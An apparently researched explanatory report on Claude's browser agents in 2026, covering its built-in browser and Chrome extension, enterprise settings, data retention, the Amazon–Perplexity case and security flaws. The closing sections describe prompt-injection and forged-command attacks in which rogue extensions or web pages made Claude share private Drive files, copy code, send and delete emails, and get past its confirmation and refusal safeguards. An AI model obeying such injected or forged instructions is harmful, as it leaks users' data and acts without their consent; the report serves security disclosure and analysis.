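The result contrasts with a test that Anthropic had commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. Anthropic's Boris Cherny had written that layered defences could reduce attacks the system hadn't seen before to approximately zero.

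Both results can be correct. By the rule of three, finding no breach in 72 scenarios is still consistent with weaknesses in about 4% of similar ones, and wunderwuzzi set out to find such a weakness. An average over many scenarios describes the risk from attackers who pick a method more or less at random, rather than from a determined attacker who searches for one that works and reuses it.

The attack doesn't carry over directly to the Chrome panel, where Claude's code runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers rather than on the user's computer. But it shows that a chain of innocent-looking steps can get past the combined safeguards. wunderwuzzi concludes that auto mode is no substitute for isolating an agent and monitoring what it does. Isolation is hard in a browser that is logged in to many of the user's accounts. A separate browser profile without important accounts probably comes closest.

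### Newer models, and the problem of pasted text

Anthropic has released several models since these tests. The system card for Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, describes it as Anthropic's most robust model to date on the Gray Swan benchmark. Fable 5.1 is the same model with more safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. According to its system card, it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test Anthropic reported.

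Cheaper models also seem to be improving. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports on Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. This matters because people are likely to choose smaller models for routine browsing in which nobody watches every page.

Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their messages. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the model as better protected against web pages but less protected against text that staff paste in. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the handling of pasted text among the model's behavioural differences from Opus 5.

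The browser safeguards may not help much with pasted text. It doesn't reach Claude through a tool, where the probes would scan it, and the action classifier receives it as part of the user's message. If a pasted email contains a hidden request to forward some invoices, the classifier could treat that request as the user's own. Someone who wants help with a suspicious email is therefore probably safer letting Claude read it in the open tab than copying it into the side panel.

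## August to December 2026: a built-in browser, one Claude, and the rivals

On 26 August, the day Claude in Chrome left beta, Anthropic also gave Cowork its own browser inside the Claude desktop app. Until then, Cowork had needed the extension, and therefore the user's own Chrome, to operate a website. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* explains that many web tasks "don't need your browser, just a browser". When a task involves a website, the new browser opens beside the conversation, and the user can watch Claude open pages, click, type and fill in forms.

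Claude Code has a similar browser pane for programmers. According to 9to5Mac, it uses a profile with none of the user's saved logins or history, and Anthropic recommends it for testing apps and for sites that work without identifying the user. Cowork's browser also starts out empty, but users can add logins, which Claude keeps.

### The two browsers compared

Claude can do the same things on a web page in either browser, under the same safeguards. The browsers differ mostly in what else Claude can reach from them.

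| | Built-in browser | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Tabs | Claude's own; it can't see the user's tabs or bookmarks | The user's, including the page already open |
| Logins | Only those the user imports or enters there | The accounts the user is already signed in to |
| Where it runs | Claude desktop app on macOS, Windows or Linux (beta) | Google Chrome on a computer, with the extension |
| Default for | People without the extension or new to browser use in Cowork | People who already use the extension |
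| Enterprise plans | Off until the organisation enables it | The organisation decides |
| Tasks started on a phone or the web | Desktop app must be open and online | A computer must be connected, but the app can be closed |
| If preferred but unavailable | Claude tells the user and continues in Chrome | Claude tells the user and continues in the built-in browser |

Users can change the default in the settings or ask for the other browser for a single task.

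Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether Claude in Chrome can be used from a phone while the desktop app is closed. Its guide to cloud sessions lists Claude in Chrome among the functions that need the app open, but according to its help article on the built-in browser, the extension works with the app closed. Anyone who plans to rely on this away from the office should probably test it first.

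The rule in the last row of the table can give Claude access to accounts the user meant to keep from it. Suppose a bookkeeper chooses the built-in browser to keep Claude away from the company's mailbox and payroll system, then closes the desktop app, leaves Chrome running and starts a task by phone. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude reports that the built-in browser is unavailable and continues in Chrome, where the bookkeeper is signed in to everything. The notice helps only if the bookkeeper reads it in time. Naming the browser in the request is safer, because Claude then has to ask before using the other one. Removing the extension prevents the switch.

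### Importing logins, and 1Password

When the built-in browser first opens, it offers to import the user's login cookies from another browser. The user chooses which sites to include, and Claude can then work on those sites without the user logging in again.

Anthropic leaves banking, email and single sign-on sites unticked. Single sign-on lets people use one login, usually an employer's, for many services. Anthropic doesn't explain the choice, but access to a mailbox or a single sign-on page can also give access to other accounts. In Brave's 2025 attack on the Comet browser, for example, the agent read a one-time login code in the victim's open Gmail.

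Those sites are excluded only by default, and users can tick them too. Some will be tempted to, since many employees reach nearly all their work software through single sign-on. If they leave the single sign-on site unticked, they will probably have to sign in again whenever an imported login expires.

On a Mac, users can import logins from Chrome, Edge or Firefox, but not Safari. On Windows and Linux, they can import them only from Firefox, so a Windows user whose logins are all in Chrome has to sign in to each site by hand.

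These logins carry over to later Cowork sessions on the same computer. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* (2026) calls the browser "disposable", which doesn't fit well with saved logins, though it also warns about them. Someone who signs in to a new portal every week could eventually have many of the same logins in the built-in browser as in Chrome.

eWeek makes a better point about who has to act. In the built-in browser, Claude has no accounts until the user adds them one at a time. In Chrome, the accounts are already there, and what holds Claude back is the list of blocked sites, the site permissions and the checks on its actions. An attacker might get past such a check, or the user might click through it, but an attacker can't misuse a login that isn't in the browser.

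Some early reports missed the import feature. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Quietly Cutting Google Out of the Equation* says the browser cannot access online accounts unless the user enters the details manually, and concludes that it is meant for quick searches for public information. *Claude now has its own browser* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, reaches much the same conclusion. Both also wrongly report that the browser was on by default for Enterprise customers, whose administrators had to enable it.

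Anthropic's 1Password feature, in beta for Mac users, lets Claude log in without seeing the password, so a hidden instruction can't make Claude repeat it. The user also has to approve the login, which makes it hard for an attacker to start one unnoticed. But once the login succeeds, Claude has the same access as after a cookie import, so the account's security still depends on the other safeguards.

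### Replacement or division of labour

Anthropic suggests the built-in browser for work that users want to hand over while they do something else, such as gathering research for a report or collecting the month's invoices from a vendor portal. It recommends Claude in Chrome for work on a page the user already has open, such as updating a customer database, working through an inbox or editing a document.

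Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had used almost the same invoice job to show what the new Chrome panel was for. For tasks like this, the built-in browser looks like a replacement for the panel. It needs no installation, is the default for newcomers, and works for people who normally use Safari, Firefox or Edge, where Anthropic doesn't support the extension.

The extension is still used for tasks on a page the user already has open. Someone who is halfway through a document and wants the third paragraph shortened would gain nothing from having Claude open a second copy elsewhere. Some people will also prefer Chrome because they don't want to maintain two sets of logins. But Anthropic has given the newer, built-in browser the larger part of what it advertised in August.

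This division makes routine tasks less risky, because an agent can now read forty unfamiliar web pages for a report without also having access to the user's email. The extension still handles the more dangerous work, such as going through an inbox full of messages from strangers.

### 16 September: Cowork and chat become one Claude

Three weeks later Anthropic began to merge Cowork with Claude's ordinary chat. Users had previously chosen chat for a quick answer and Cowork for a finished report. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced that Pro and Max subscribers can use Cowork's abilities from any conversation. Their existing chats, tasks, projects, connectors and skills carry over.

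The change reached people gradually. Vonk (2026), in *Cowork and chat become one Claude*, notes that two accounts on the same plan could get it on different days and that users couldn't switch it on themselves. Anyone who still saw separate "Chat" and "Cowork" buttons in the message box didn't have it yet. Team and Free users were to get it later, and Enterprise administrators were to get at least 30 days' notice.

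*Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, described the merger as part of a push to build a "superapp", one program for many kinds of work. Anthropic also added new document and presentation tools that day. In October, it still listed Claude Cowork as a separate product.

Vonk's main observation is that the model, rather than the user, now chooses between an answer and a long job. This matters for browser use because choosing chat used to be a rough way of telling Claude to answer and leave everything else alone. In the merged version, Claude might answer a loosely worded question about a supplier's prices in two lines, or it might decide to look them up on the supplier's site.

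The permission setting limits the consequences of a wrong guess. According to Vonk, each conversation had its own setting, automatic or manual, and manual was the default at launch. But in late October Anthropic began switching most of its apps to automatic approval. For people who got both changes, the classifier now reviews most steps in a conversation that may have started as a simple question. People who don't want Claude to act without their approval now have to choose manual approval or tell it not to take any action.

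### October and November: ways around the browser

Several of Anthropic's autumn launches let Claude use outside services without opening a web page. On 21 October the company opened a waitlist for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States to use Claude Duet, a separate app for phones and the web. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an agent that monitors a user's connected apps, sends a short brief each morning and interrupts during the day only when something needs attention. The agent also handles tasks such as scheduling meetings or preparing a sales forecast.

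Anthropic took Duet's defences against prompt injection from its research on browser use, and the action classifier approves Duet's steps. Duet also has a new classifier that checks each message for leaks of sensitive information. Anthropic explains that an agent that reads email and sends messages is constantly deciding where information should go. Claude in Chrome makes the same decisions when it works through an open inbox.

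On 10 November Anthropic let partner companies embed their apps in Claude. Anthropic's list of announcements, *Articles* (2026), presents this as a way for the user and Claude to work in the same tool without switching tabs. Personal Finance, the bank-linking feature released five days earlier, does not use the browser either.

All of these still depend on somebody building a link to the service, so agents still need the browser for sites without one, such as a small supplier's invoice portal or a site whose owner would rather keep agents out.

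### Where rivals put their agents

Google and Microsoft have built their assistants into their own browsers, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge, so neither has to persuade its browser's users to install an extension. Perplexity had no browser and made one, Comet, which people have to adopt before they can use its agent.

OpenAI tried the same with Atlas, a standalone browser, and shut it down in August 2026 after less than a year. According to Gizmodo, the shutdown followed the launch of a "Work" mode for ChatGPT that has its own built-in browser. OpenAI also offers a Chrome extension, according to 9to5Mac.

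eWeek suggests that Anthropic drew "the opposite lesson" from the failure of Atlas, because it doesn't ask people to give up their everyday browser. But OpenAI no longer asks them to either. By the end of August both companies offered an extension for the user's own Chrome and a separate browser for tasks the user hands over, so they seem to have drawn the same lesson. People are reluctant to change browsers, and an agent doesn't need them to.

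The two companies' separate browsers differ in where they run. MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* compares them from Anthropic's documentation, since the writer didn't yet have access to Claude's version. The browser in ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud, while Claude's runs in the desktop app and becomes unavailable when the user closes the app or turns off the computer.

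This is an odd limitation for Cowork, whose sessions had moved to Anthropic's servers in July so that work could continue with the laptop closed. But a local browser can presumably open an internal dashboard reachable only from the company's network, which a cloud browser might not be able to do. The imported logins can also stay on the user's machine, although page contents still go to Anthropic for Claude to read.

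The companies also handle logins differently. MacStories reports that ChatGPT separates the login from the model's activity and checks the login page for signs of phishing. Claude's users sign in by hand or import cookies. The MacStories writer had a mixed but promising first experience with ChatGPT's cloud browser, and concludes that isolating an agent's browsing is a good start but doesn't solve every security problem.

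### Dependence on Google

Because Claude in Chrome is an extension, Anthropic depends on a competitor, Google. Google runs the store that distributes the extension, decides what the "debugger" permission allows, and can promote Gemini inside the same window. If Google restricted that permission, Claude could lose much of its control over web pages.

Chrome accounts for close to 70% of the world's web traffic, according to figures from the analytics company Statcounter cited by Gizmodo. Gizmodo presents the built-in browser as an attempt to push Google out of that position and says Anthropic took "direct aim at Google" in its announcement. This reads a lot into a post that recommends Claude in Chrome for half of its examples and keeps Chrome as the default for everyone who already uses the extension.

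Google is an investor in Anthropic as well as a rival. It had invested $3 billion in the company by 2025, according to Nover's *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI*, and so had a stake in its success. There is no sign here that Google has tried to obstruct the extension. The built-in browser is better understood as insurance. It lets Anthropic keep offering browser use on terms it controls, and it reaches people who don't use Chrome.

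Constantin raises a separate concern about the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which puts duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the EU has designated. Article 6(3) requires them to show a choice screen at first use, where people pick from the main browsers, search engines or virtual assistants. The aim is to stop a company such as Google from using its control of Android phones to steer everyone to its own products. Constantin points out that a browser inside Claude never triggers this screen, because Anthropic isn't a gatekeeper, Claude isn't one of the services the law covers, and the user never opens the browser in the usual sense.

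This seems right as a description of the law, but the browser's location makes little difference. A standalone browser from Anthropic would also escape the duty, because the duty depends on who the company is. eWeek's word "sidesteps" therefore makes the design sound more cunning than it is. A new browser that takes traffic from Chrome also does roughly what the EU hoped a choice screen would do.

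The concern is stronger as a prediction. If agents do a large share of people's browsing, the choice of browser will mostly be a default in an AI company's settings. People will seldom see that default, so a rule about what they see at first use won't help them much. Claude does at least let its users change that default.

### Whether websites may refuse agents

A website's owner may not want an agent there, even if a customer sent it. The main American test is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over Comet. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that Comet shopped inside customers' accounts without identifying itself, and that Amazon couldn't distinguish Comet's activity from a person's.

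On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction to keep Comet out of Amazon accounts until the case is decided. She thought Amazon was likely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person or a company, and that Comet's assistant is a tool. The remaining question was whether Perplexity or the customer had accessed Amazon's computers.

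The answer depended on where the browser ran. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that, on the facts before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The customer's own browser sent the requests, so the customer accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a navigational aid. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

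Both of Claude's browsers run on the user's computer, so the same reasoning could well apply to them. It would apply less easily to a cloud browser such as ChatGPT's, whose requests presumably come from the AI company's servers. The court didn't rule on Claude's browsers or on cloud browsers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. It covers only the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws, on the facts of this case, and leaves open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

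The ruling also does little to protect users. In a footnote, the court wrote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, suggests that Amazon might bring claims against Perplexity's customers if they are the ones who access the site. Claude users may face a similar risk, because Anthropic's guidance makes them responsible for whatever Claude does in their browser. Few people have probably checked whether their suppliers' terms allow agents.

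Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, as *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the complaint Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the statement was about whether those servers contact Amazon directly, it concerns the fact on which the August ruling rests. A final decision is probably some way off, since in May Chesney set the trial for 27 September 2027, according to *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* (Miller, 2026).

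Amazon hasn't waited for it, and in the same week in September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's terms. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see passwords. Constantin also reports a more commercial objection, that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on Amazon's shopping pages.

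Websites can therefore refuse agents, at least for now, by forbidding them in their terms and blocking the ones they recognise. However, an American website may struggle to use hacking laws against the company behind an agent that works in the customer's own browser. Shops have a motive to refuse agents because they earn money from what people notice while browsing. But a supplier loses nothing when a customer uses Claude to download last month's invoice, and may be paid sooner.

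## August to November 2026: company controls and stored data

Employers can also block Claude from a website, and unlike Amazon, they don't have to recognise the agent first. On Team and Enterprise plans, the administrators Anthropic calls owners decide which of Claude's browsers employees may use and which sites Claude may open in them.

### What an employer can set

An employer can turn Claude in Chrome and the built-in browser on or off separately. The table gives the defaults that Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* listed in late November 2026. The last column is for Enterprise customers that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of health data.

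| Setting | Team | Enterprise | Enterprise with HIPAA enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | On | On, unless already disabled | Off |
| Built-in browser | On | On, unless already turned off | Off |
| Importing logins into the built-in browser | On | On | Off |
| Cowork sessions in the cloud | On | Off | Off |

The cloud sessions setting also determines which side panel employees see, because the new Cowork panel runs on Anthropic's servers. If cloud sessions are off, employees get the classic panel. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, the Cowork panel replaces it automatically, without a reinstall, once the employer turns cloud sessions on. New tasks in Chrome then start with automatic approval, even if the administrator turned on cloud sessions for another reason, such as running reports overnight. The employer can also remove the automatic approval mode.

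Owners can list the sites Claude may open, the sites it may never open, or both. The same list applies to both browsers, although in late August Anthropic had described it only for the extension. The list restricts only Claude. If an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still opens, with a notice at the top, but Claude can't use its tools there.

Companies can separately limit which internet addresses Cowork may contact, but those limits don't apply to Claude in Chrome. An administrator who has limited Cowork to a few approved domains could easily assume that the extension is limited too.

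None of this helps if an employee installs the extension on a work computer and signs in with a personal Pro account. Anthropic offers a Chrome policy that ties the extension to the employer's organisation, and companies that manage Chrome centrally can stop people from installing it. On 5 November, Anthropic added a similar block on personal accounts to the desktop app, in beta for Enterprise customers, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Enterprise Security Controls* (2026).

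### How the Enterprise default changed

When Anthropic announced the new panel on 12 August, Claude in Chrome was off by default on Enterprise plans. Two weeks later, both it and the built-in browser were off by default. By 5 October, according to a version of Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* from that date, both were on unless the organisation had disabled them.

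Anthropic didn't mention the change in its release notes for those weeks. An administrator who wanted the extension off in August had no reason to touch the switch, because it was already off. Anthropic doesn't explain whether leaving it alone counts as having disabled the extension, so companies in this position have reason to check the setting.

The change matters less for the extension than for the built-in browser. Someone still has to install the extension, and Anthropic says that most Enterprise customers already control which extensions their staff can add. The built-in browser comes with the desktop app, so employees don't have to install anything else, and they can import their logins unless their employer has turned that off.

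The new default also makes it harder to follow Anthropic's own advice on introducing the extension. Anthropic tells owners to read the safety guide before they enable it, start with a short list of trusted sites, limit who can install it during a pilot, and expand later. If the extension is already on, employees may use it before anyone has drawn up a list.

### Organisations with health data

HIPAA generally requires hospitals, insurers and similar organisations to sign a business associate agreement with any outside company that handles identifiable patient data for them. The agreement legally obliges the company to protect the data. Anthropic offers one to Enterprise customers, but says it takes effect only after the Primary Owner, the account's most senior administrator, has activated the HIPAA settings and accepted the agreement. Covering Cowork on employees' computers requires further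 configuration. The agreement doesn't cover Cowork in the cloud or Claude in Chrome, even if an owner has turned the extension on.

Suppose a clinic receptionist asks Claude to move an appointment in the patient records system, which has no connector. Claude reads the page, so the patient's details go to Anthropic without the contract that HIPAA requires. The clinic may have broken the law, even if Claude moved the appointment correctly and no attacker was involved. Anthropic recommends against using the extension on any page with regulated data.

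Anthropic's default settings make this mistake less likely. In organisations with HIPAA enabled, an owner has to turn the extension on, and Claude still can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the general rule. The clinic could allow the shop where it orders printer paper and keep the records system blocked.

The further configuration makes cloud sessions and the built-in browser unavailable, and no setting restores them, but an owner can still turn on Claude in Chrome with the classic panel. Claude can then use only the browser where employees are signed in to their accounts. Anthropic may have had to remove the built-in browser because it couldn't include it in the agreement, which covers Cowork in the desktop app. The extension is a separate product outside the agreement.

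### What Anthropic stores

Since August, the panel has saved each conversation, including Claude's screenshots, to the user's history. The salaries in a staff spreadsheet may therefore stay in the account after the task is finished. Anthropic advises people not to open the panel on pages with information they don't want stored. On a work account, the employer may see it too. The Primary Owner can request exports that may include employees' conversations, according to Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*

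When the action classifier checks a screenshot, Anthropic may keep a second copy in its record of the check. Anthropic doesn't say how long it keeps these copies or whether deleting the session deletes them.

For conversations it is more specific. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers individual plans, and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers Team and Enterprise. The main periods are the same in both:

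- A deleted conversation disappears from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's servers within 30 days.
- If an automated system flags a conversation as violating the usage policy, Anthropic can keep it for up to two years, and the system's scores for up to seven.
- If a user sends feedback, such as a thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the data that goes with it for five years.

On Enterprise plans, Anthropic keeps conversations that nobody deletes indefinitely unless an owner sets a limit, which must be at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, a chat inside a project follows the project's limit, and projects have none by default. A company that sets a 90-day limit only for chats will therefore still keep project chats after 90 days. When Anthropic deletes a chat, it also deletes any cloud sessions that Claude started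 from it, but it is less clear what happens to a session that began in Chrome's side panel.

Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts or Claude's answers after responding. These agreements don't cover Claude in Chrome or Cowork, even for companies that rely on them elsewhere.

### Whether Anthropic trains on it

By default, Anthropic doesn't train its models on what Enterprise customers enter or what Claude replies, according to Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions*. On Pro and Max, training depends mainly on a user setting. If the user allows training, Anthropic can keep the data for up to five years in a form that doesn't identify the user. Whatever the setting, it may use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its safety systems.

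Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that if users allow training, the company can use data it collects through the Chrome extension, but not the raw content that connectors retrieve, unless someone copies it into the conversation. The same email may therefore become training data if Claude reads it in an open Gmail tab, but not if Claude fetches it through a mail connector. The sender has no say in either case. Users can turn off the training setting at any time, but this doesn't remove their data from models that Anthropic has already trained.

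### The gap in the logs

Anthropic offers companies three records for investigating mistakes, such as Claude forwarding the wrong file. The audit log lists events such as changes to settings. The Compliance API lets a company's own software retrieve conversations, for example for a lawsuit, and a data export is a copy of the account's data. In March 2026, none of them included Cowork activity, and Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned customers against using Cowork for regulated work.

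Part of this gap had closed by 11 August, the day before the new panel appeared. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta for Enterprise customers, who can retrieve a transcript of each session's prompts, responses and tool use, with the user's email address and timestamps.

By late November Anthropic had removed the general warning. In its documentation, Anthropic confirms that the Compliance API includes Cowork but doesn't say whether audit logs and data exports do, so customers can't assume that they now do. At least one relevant event still has no audit log entry of its own. If an administrator lets employees import logins into the built-in browser, the change appears only in the Compliance API.

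Anthropic says the API covers Claude on the web, the desktop app and the mobile app, but doesn't mention the Chrome panel. The panel's Cowork sessions are ordinary cloud sessions, so the API probably covers them too. Coverage of the classic panel, which Enterprise employees get by default, is less certain because its conversations aren't Cowork sessions. A company that may need these records as evidence could run a short test task in the panel and check whether it appears in the API's results.

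Companies can also stream Cowork's activity to their security software through OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. According to Anthropic's April announcement, the stream shows which tools Claude used, which files it read or changed, and whether each action was approved manually or automatically. The approval record would help after an incident, since it shows whether an employee had a chance to stop the action. But Anthropic warns that the stream doesn't replace audit logging for compliance.

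### The controls of 5 November

Anthropic released security features for Enterprise customers on 5 November, most of them in beta. Digital Matters lists several that relate to the browser, but none that add Cowork to the audit log or the exports.

The security center compares a company's settings for chat, Cowork and Claude Code with Anthropic's recommendations and marks each as passed or failed. It could alert an administrator to a default that has changed. However, it can't read settings that a company applies through its device management software, and it doesn't correct anything itself.

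Inference hooks, which had been in beta since August and became generally available in November, let a company block data before it reaches Claude. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) describes how the company's own server inspects every prompt and tool result, then allows or blocks it. A web page reaches Claude as a tool result, so a company could in principle block any page that contains a customer's card number. A filter that searches only text would presumably miss the same number in a screenshot.

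Two other features are of limited use for the new panel because its sessions run in the cloud. An administrator can now sign an employee out everywhere, for example if a laptop is stolen, but cloud sessions keep running. Companies can also run their own security sensor inside Cowork's virtual machine, but only for sessions on the employee's computer.

### The advice and the advertising

In its August post on the built-in browser, Anthropic recommended the extension for updating a customer database and working through an inbox. Its safety guide, which also warns about work accounts, strongly advises against using the extension on "sites containing personal information of others". As written, this advice conflicts with the recommendation, because a customer database consists of other people's personal information, and so does most of an inbox.

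Anthropic has revised the guide since late October and kept these warnings, so users have to treat them as current, though they may be left over from the pilot, when the safeguards were much weaker.

As a compromise, the guide also suggests that organisations with sensitive data restrict Claude to a short list of approved tools. This stops Claude from opening an attacker's website to deliver stolen data. It does little against an attack inside an approved site such as webmail, where Claude can send data out by email. The list also doesn't keep customers' details out of the screenshots and saved sessions.

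The extension is easier to justify for an internal dashboard of stock levels, where only employees can add text and there is little personal data to lose. A supplier's invoice portal is almost as easy to justify. For email, a company could leave webmail off the allowlist and give Claude a mail connector that can read messages and save drafts but can't send them.

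## March to November 2026: flaws that let other extensions command Claude

Site lists and approval settings limit what Claude may do with a request, but they don't check whether the user sent it. Between March and November 2026, security researchers disclosed five flaws that let an attacker give Claude orders in the user's name. The first worked from any website, and the other four needed a malicious or compromised extension in the victim's browser.

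### Injected text and forged commands

Unlike a prompt injection, which reaches Claude inside something it reads, a forged command arrives through the same channel as the user's own messages, so Claude is working as intended when it obeys. The error is in the ordinary software around the model, which didn't check who sent the command. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) compares this to a fake remote control.

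Claude can notice that instructions hidden in a supplier's email came from the email. But if a rogue extension submits the same instructions as a message from the user, Claude has no way to tell that the user didn't write them.

Claude's resistance to injection therefore doesn't remove this danger, and the near-zero attack success rates Anthropic published in August don't measure it. The probes and the action classifier don't help much either, since both treat the forged message as the user's own. Claude may still resist an order that looks harmful regardless of who gives it, but in the published tests this caution didn't last long.

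*Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) separates software bugs, which a vendor can fix, from the agent's authority in the user's accounts, which no patch removes. Prompt injection exploits that authority. Borah's example is PleaseFix, a set of attacks shown at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. A user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise an inbox, and the attacker obtained the user's Gmail data and Google Drive files, and control of their Slack, X and Claude accounts. Borah doesn't say which model or permission mode was used, so the result is hard to compare with Anthropic's tests.

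### ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed

The first two flaws involved a feature for beginners. Anthropic's website could send the extension a practice task, and the extension passed it to Claude as if the user had typed it.

Koi's *ShadowPrompt* describes the flaw that became public in March. The extension accepted tasks from every web address under claude.ai, including one that hosted a captcha from another company, Arkose Labs. An old version of that captcha had a security hole that let an attacker send Claude any instruction. The victim only had to visit the attacker's page. Koi demonstrated that an attacker could steal lasting access to a Google account, and wrote that an attacker could also export the victim's conversations with Claude or send emails as the victim. It put the number of people using the extension at more than three million.

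Anthropic confirmed the report on 27 December 2025, a day after receiving it. On 15 January it released a version that accepted tasks only from claude.ai itself. Arkose Labs repaired the captcha on 19 February, and Koi retested everything five days later and found it fixed. Koi praised Anthropic's security team for its speed. Anyone with version 1.0.41 or later has the fix.

But the January fix still relied on the sender's address. Browser extensions can run their own scripts inside web pages, and a message from any script inside claude.ai has the right address, no matter who wrote the script. LayerX, a browser security company, reported this second flaw on 27 April and named it ClaudeBleed. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* describes the mistake as trusting where a command came from rather than who was running it.

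LayerX used a test extension with no special permissions to get Claude to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, copy source code from a private GitHub repository, and send an email. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. Claude asked for confirmation and at first consistently refused to share a company's Drive files outside the company, but LayerX found ways around both safeguards.

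Anthropic replied within a day that it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the extension that received these messages, but the version it released on 6 May kept that part and added approval requests. According to LayerX, the attack still worked if the user had chosen "Act without asking", a mode much like today's "Skip all approvals". LayerX also said an attacker could get a session without approvals even if the user hadn't chosen that mode. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reports that Anthropic didn't respond to its request for comment.

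### The July finding

Later in May, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so an attacker could no longer write the instructions. Three were practice prompts, three used DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar.

Manifold Security found that another extension could still start any of the nine tasks. The Hacker News (2026) explains that Claude's extension waited for a click on claude.ai but didn't check whether a person or a script had made it. In the default mode at the time, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking".

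The higher rating seems too high for a flaw limited to a fixed list of tasks. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* mentions one task that finds promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links, which would be unwelcome but not catastrophic. Neither outlet describes a way for the attacker to collect what Claude reads. Malwarebytes warned that a rogue extension could have Claude send emails or copy private code, but that warning fits ClaudeBleed before the May restriction better than it fits the July finding.

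Manifold also found that the side panel could start with all permission checks off. Only Anthropic's own extension could start it that way, so an attacker would have needed another flaw first. Anthropic closed the report as informative, arguing that the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. That was a fair answer while nobody could carry out the attack, but LayerX had abused the panel's start-up in May, so the risk was not purely theoretical.

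Anthropic's handling of the forged click is harder to defend. It closed Manifold's report because the ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem and, in its words, "remains open pending a complete fix". By 9 June it had marked its internal report as resolved. Yet the relevant code in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, was identical to the code Manifold had reported in May, eight releases earlier. The Hacker News unpacked that version and confirmed that the code was unchanged. As of 14 July, Anthropic had neither released a patch nor responded publicly.

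It is unclear whether the flaw still existed when the Cowork panel arrived five weeks later. Borah wrote in September that the ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed bugs were both closed, but cited only the partial fix from May for ClaudeBleed. If the forged click still worked, the panel's new default of automatic approval made it more dangerous, because Manifold's lower rating depended on a person approving the task.

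### BragJack: the same mistake in five products

The weakness also affects other companies' products. On 16 September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported on BragJack, a method from the security company Forever Security. In all five products the company tested, a browser component carries out actions on instructions from one trusted web page. An extension can't instruct that component directly, but it can alter the page.

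The table gives some of Forever Security's results and what each company paid for the report.

| Product | Control the AI agent | Read files on the computer | Use camera and microphone | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Yes | Yes | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | No | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Yes | No | No | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | No | $900 |
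| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | No | $600 |

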